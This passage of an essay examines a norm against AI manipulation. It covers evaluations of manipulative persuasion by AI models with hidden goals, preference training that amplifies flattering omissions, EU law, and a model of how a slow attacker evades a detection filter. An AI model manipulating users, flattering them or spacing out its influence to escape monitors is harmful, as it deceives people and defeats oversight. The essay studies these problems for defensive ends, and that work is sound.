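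These rules are in the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions and honesty about what a model can do. The notes list no change to the rules on persuasion, though both revisions included small edits that the notes don't specify.

### Whether written values change behaviour

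In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations, and another OpenAI model graded the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Newer models would probably have scored somewhat higher anyway, because the rules had changed since OpenAI trained the older ones. The conversations are mostly simple everyday requests and cover 225 rules, with fewer than three conversations per rule on average, so the overall score is weak evidence of how a model would treat a reluctant patient.

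Minder and colleagues provide better causal evidence, because they trained otherwise similar models with and without written values. One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it to keep the drug available. Models trained on the values from the start did 18 percentage points better at avoiding the risky choice than models trained without them, and 19 points better than models trained on them only near the end. The first group also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest.

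The researchers then filtered the last stage of training to remove every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The models trained on the values early still cited that article 21% as often as usual, while the standard model never did. So values from early training can persist in the finished assistant, although citing a rule is easier than following it.

Further training on chemistry lessons also weakened the effect, though mixing in a small number of safety examples restored most of it. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The researchers inferred the models' choices from the probability each model gave to each option, because models often hedge when they write freely. These results don't show whether such a model would mention the muscle pain.

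### How researchers measure manipulation

An evaluation can count how often a model uses manipulative techniques, or it can measure how far people's beliefs move. Google DeepMind did both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of shifting their views in one direction. One version of the model had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, while another had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A third group of participants instead read cards that also favoured one side.

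An automated judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model given only a goal.

The difference in beliefs was much less tidy:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed minds more than the cards did, with no detectable difference between them. More than three times as many manipulative responses bought no measurable extra persuasion.
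- On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing the views of people who leaned the other way.
- On supplements, the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than either the other version or the cards. The version with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

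The last result gives the strict version some support because it suggests that a good set of cards can help with a health decision as much as a conversation can. But the supplements were fictitious, so no participant had spent a month putting off taking them. Results also differed by country, with significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

Testing for the norm would require counting the eight cues, measuring belief change, and checking what the model left out. The cues don't include omission, so a developer could reduce the count to zero and still have a model that hides the muscle pain. A developer who tracked only belief change would treat a patient convinced by accurate figures the same as one convinced by a lie.

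Judging manipulation is also hard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained people agreed only moderately when rating conversations for manipulation. An AI judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57, accounting for about a third of the variation. Participants' beliefs moved by 15.8 points on average, but this figure does not measure the effect of manipulation, because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim.

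### Why approval is a poor reward

Developers train assistants partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer the answers that the norm warns against, such as flattering ones. Even a small preference can have a large effect. In a common method, developers fit a scoring model to people's choices between pairs of answers. They then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. If people prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and *β* is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of this training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by

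(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

Suppose patients prefer a cheerful answer that omits muscle pain to a franker one 55% of the time, and *β* is 0.1. The odds of the assistant giving the cheerful answer rise by a factor of (0.55 ÷ 0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4. An assistant that had given the two answers equally often would now give the cheerful one 88% of the time, even though patients prefer the franker one 45% of the time.

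People also can't mark an answer down for an omission they haven't noticed. The patient rates the conversation the same day, before his legs start to ache in the spring. A developer could collect ratings later, or show him the full list of side effects before asking for one. That would be slower and more expensive, and later ratings would partly reflect luck, since most patients never get the muscle pain. Rewarding correct answers also helps where somebody knows the right answer.

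### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system also has the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, as the law firm Wiggin explains.

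The Commission's original proposal mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had the other two added. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. That rule suits AI systems, which may learn to manipulate without anyone intending it.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, so companies had been subject to it for 22 months by December 2026. The Observatory says the European Commission adopted guidelines for the ban on February 4, 2025, but the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is dated July 29. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could interpret the ban's conditions differently.

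The norm is far stricter than the law on subliminal techniques. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists systems that use these techniques to encourage healthy choices, such as giving up smoking, among those the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm. By the same reasoning, an app could probably flash "statins are safe" at the patient too briefly for him to notice. Every version of the norm forbids this, even if statins are safe for him.

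The ban would miss several other breaches. It concerns behaviour, so it doesn't cover a system that plants a false belief nobody acts on. Neither the claim about the flood barrier in the resident's letter nor a writing assistant that moves opinions by half a point is likely to cause anyone significant harm. A bare answer on a serious matter breaks the strict and default versions of the norm, but it isn't a manipulative technique. The ban would usually miss flattery too, unless the flattery led to something like a ruined marriage or a dangerous medical decision. Many small shifts in opinion could together cause a group significant harm, for instance by deciding a vote, but a regulator would struggle to prove it.

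These gaps are partly deliberate. It makes sense for a legal ban to be narrower than a standard of good conduct, because a state that punished companies for every unsupported claim would have to police ordinary conversation. But the harm condition makes the ban hard to test in advance. As *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out, researchers can't ethically cause real harm to participants, so their experiments measure much milder effects than the law requires.

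### Screening by a person's own AI

People might not have to rely on developers and regulators if their own AI systems read incoming messages first. Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate as a way to supervise AI, has imagined a future in which these systems tell people what effect a message is meant to have before they decide whether to read it.

Some evidence suggests this could work on crude manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people talked to an AI agent with a hidden objective, and some saw notices during the chat that pointed out its manipulative tactics. Those without the notices moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the agent's objective, and those with them moved 3.3. The notices did not affect how confident people were in their final beliefs. But both groups faced a manipulative agent, so the comparison doesn't show how often honest conversations would set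 off false alarms.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a harder case in reply to Christiano. Someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for years, until he believes some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Every message looks like part of a normal conversation about what is right. Dai asked how a filter could tell such a conversation from a real one.

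Christiano answered that spotting manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker's AI drafts several natural messages and sends the most effective one, an equally capable defender can see how effective it is. One such message could be chance, but after several the defender would see a pattern.

A simple model supports the answer and shows its limits. In it, the attacker's AI writes four natural drafts of each message and sends the one that most favours the ideology. The defender ranks each message from 0 to 1 by how much it favours the ideology compared with natural messages. This attacker is 4*u*³ times as likely as an honest correspondent to send a message of rank *u*. On average, each message from the attacker multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1.9, so a defender who starts at 1,000 to 1 against an attack would reach even odds after about 11 messages.

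If the attacker instead picks the best draft for only one message in ten, chosen at random, and sends an ordinary draft for the rest, the defender needs about 1,100 messages to detect the influence. By then the attacker has sent around 110 hand-picked messages, ten times as many as the hasty attacker. Slow influence is therefore harder to detect and achieves more before the defender detects it.

The model also makes the defender's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that honest messages don't lean either way. A friend who sincerely holds the ideology will also favour it in message after message. Christiano accepted that a defender, who never sees the unsent drafts, may be unable to tell a suspicious lean from an honest discussion that is heading towards a sound conclusion. He thought this would happen mainly when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the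 defender doesn't. Dai's example was about morality, where people disagree about which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth, so an AI may be unable to find the error even in a bad argument.

Dai also worried that filters might mistake an honest but unexpected change of mind for manipulation by an attacker. The person's own AI might warn them that voicing the new view could get them blocked. Moral discussion would then depend on which views the filters classed as normal, and anyone who proposed improving the filters could also look like an attacker.

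The norm suggests that a filter should deliver a suspect message with an explanation instead of silently blocking it, because silent blocking changes what the filter's owner believes without offering a reason. If a supplement seller writes to the patient that statins are poison, the patient should see the message, a note on which claim is false, and a source he can open. This does little against the slow attacker, but it lets the patient overrule the filter when it is wrong.

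### What the norm costs

The most obvious drawback is the time documents take to read. If an assistant attached a three-minute page to each of 20 answers a day, the user would spend an hour a day reading these pages. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma for people whose lives are already full of complicated choices. They may be overwhelmed without AI help, but if AI frames their choices for them, they end up with "autocomplete for life". The paper proposes that assistants ask Socratic questions so that users reach their own judgments. An assistant could ask the patient how large a benefit would make a daily tablet worthwhile. Answering would take him less effort than reading a sheet, but questions can also lead people, and they leave him with nothing to show his doctor. The default version also saves time, by keeping documents for decisions that matter.

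Even a sheet has to put something first, and patients may react differently if the benefits come before the side effects. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that this sort of influence is inevitable. Koralus replies that researchers have found it difficult to identify reliable framing effects, and that for many choices a wide range of equivalent layouts would lead to about the same decisions. A developer can test two layouts by giving each to half of the readers. If the two groups decide differently, the layout is influencing their decisions.

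A second problem is that the norm disadvantages people who can't read technical material. If the patient finds percentages confusing, the sheet leaves him no better able to judge than a bare answer would, and better-educated patients gain an advantage. But an artifact needn't be technical. It could be a drawing of 100 men with 12 shaded, or a recording in the patient's first language. Marchal and colleagues expect that AI teaching could adapt to each learner and give more people access to specialised knowledge. However, simpler versions leave more out, and readers rarely notice omissions. The drawing should therefore come with the full sheet, so that his daughter or a nurse can check the drawing for him.

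Emergencies are a serious problem for the strict version. If the patient writes that he has a crushing pain in his chest, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance. The strict version therefore needs an exception, but any such exception invites abuse, since false urgency is one of the manipulative cues that Google DeepMind's judge looked for. The exception could be limited to the emergency itself, with a written explanation once he is safe. Emergencies are easier to handle under the other two versions. The minimal version permits an honest instruction, and the default version could let the assistant postpone the document because of the delay it would cause.

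The last objection is that the norm sets a higher standard for AI than anyone sets for human teachers. A chemistry teacher tells a class that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, and nobody demands a source.

Part of the reply is about scale. A teacher with 150 new pupils a year reaches 6,000 people in a 40-year career, and those pupils have other teachers who make different mistakes. A popular AI system talks to hundreds of millions of people and can pass the same mistake on to all of them. An AI system can also produce a document much more easily than a teacher, who would have to give up an evening to write one. School lessons are also more open to inspection than they seem, because pupils have textbooks that other people have checked.

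These replies justify asking AI for more documents than we ask of teachers, but they don't justify limiting it to documents. Good teachers also argue, answer questions and sometimes ask a class to accept something that will make sense next term. The strict version would stop an AI tutor from doing any of this, while the default version would allow it as long as pupils could look up the things that mattered.
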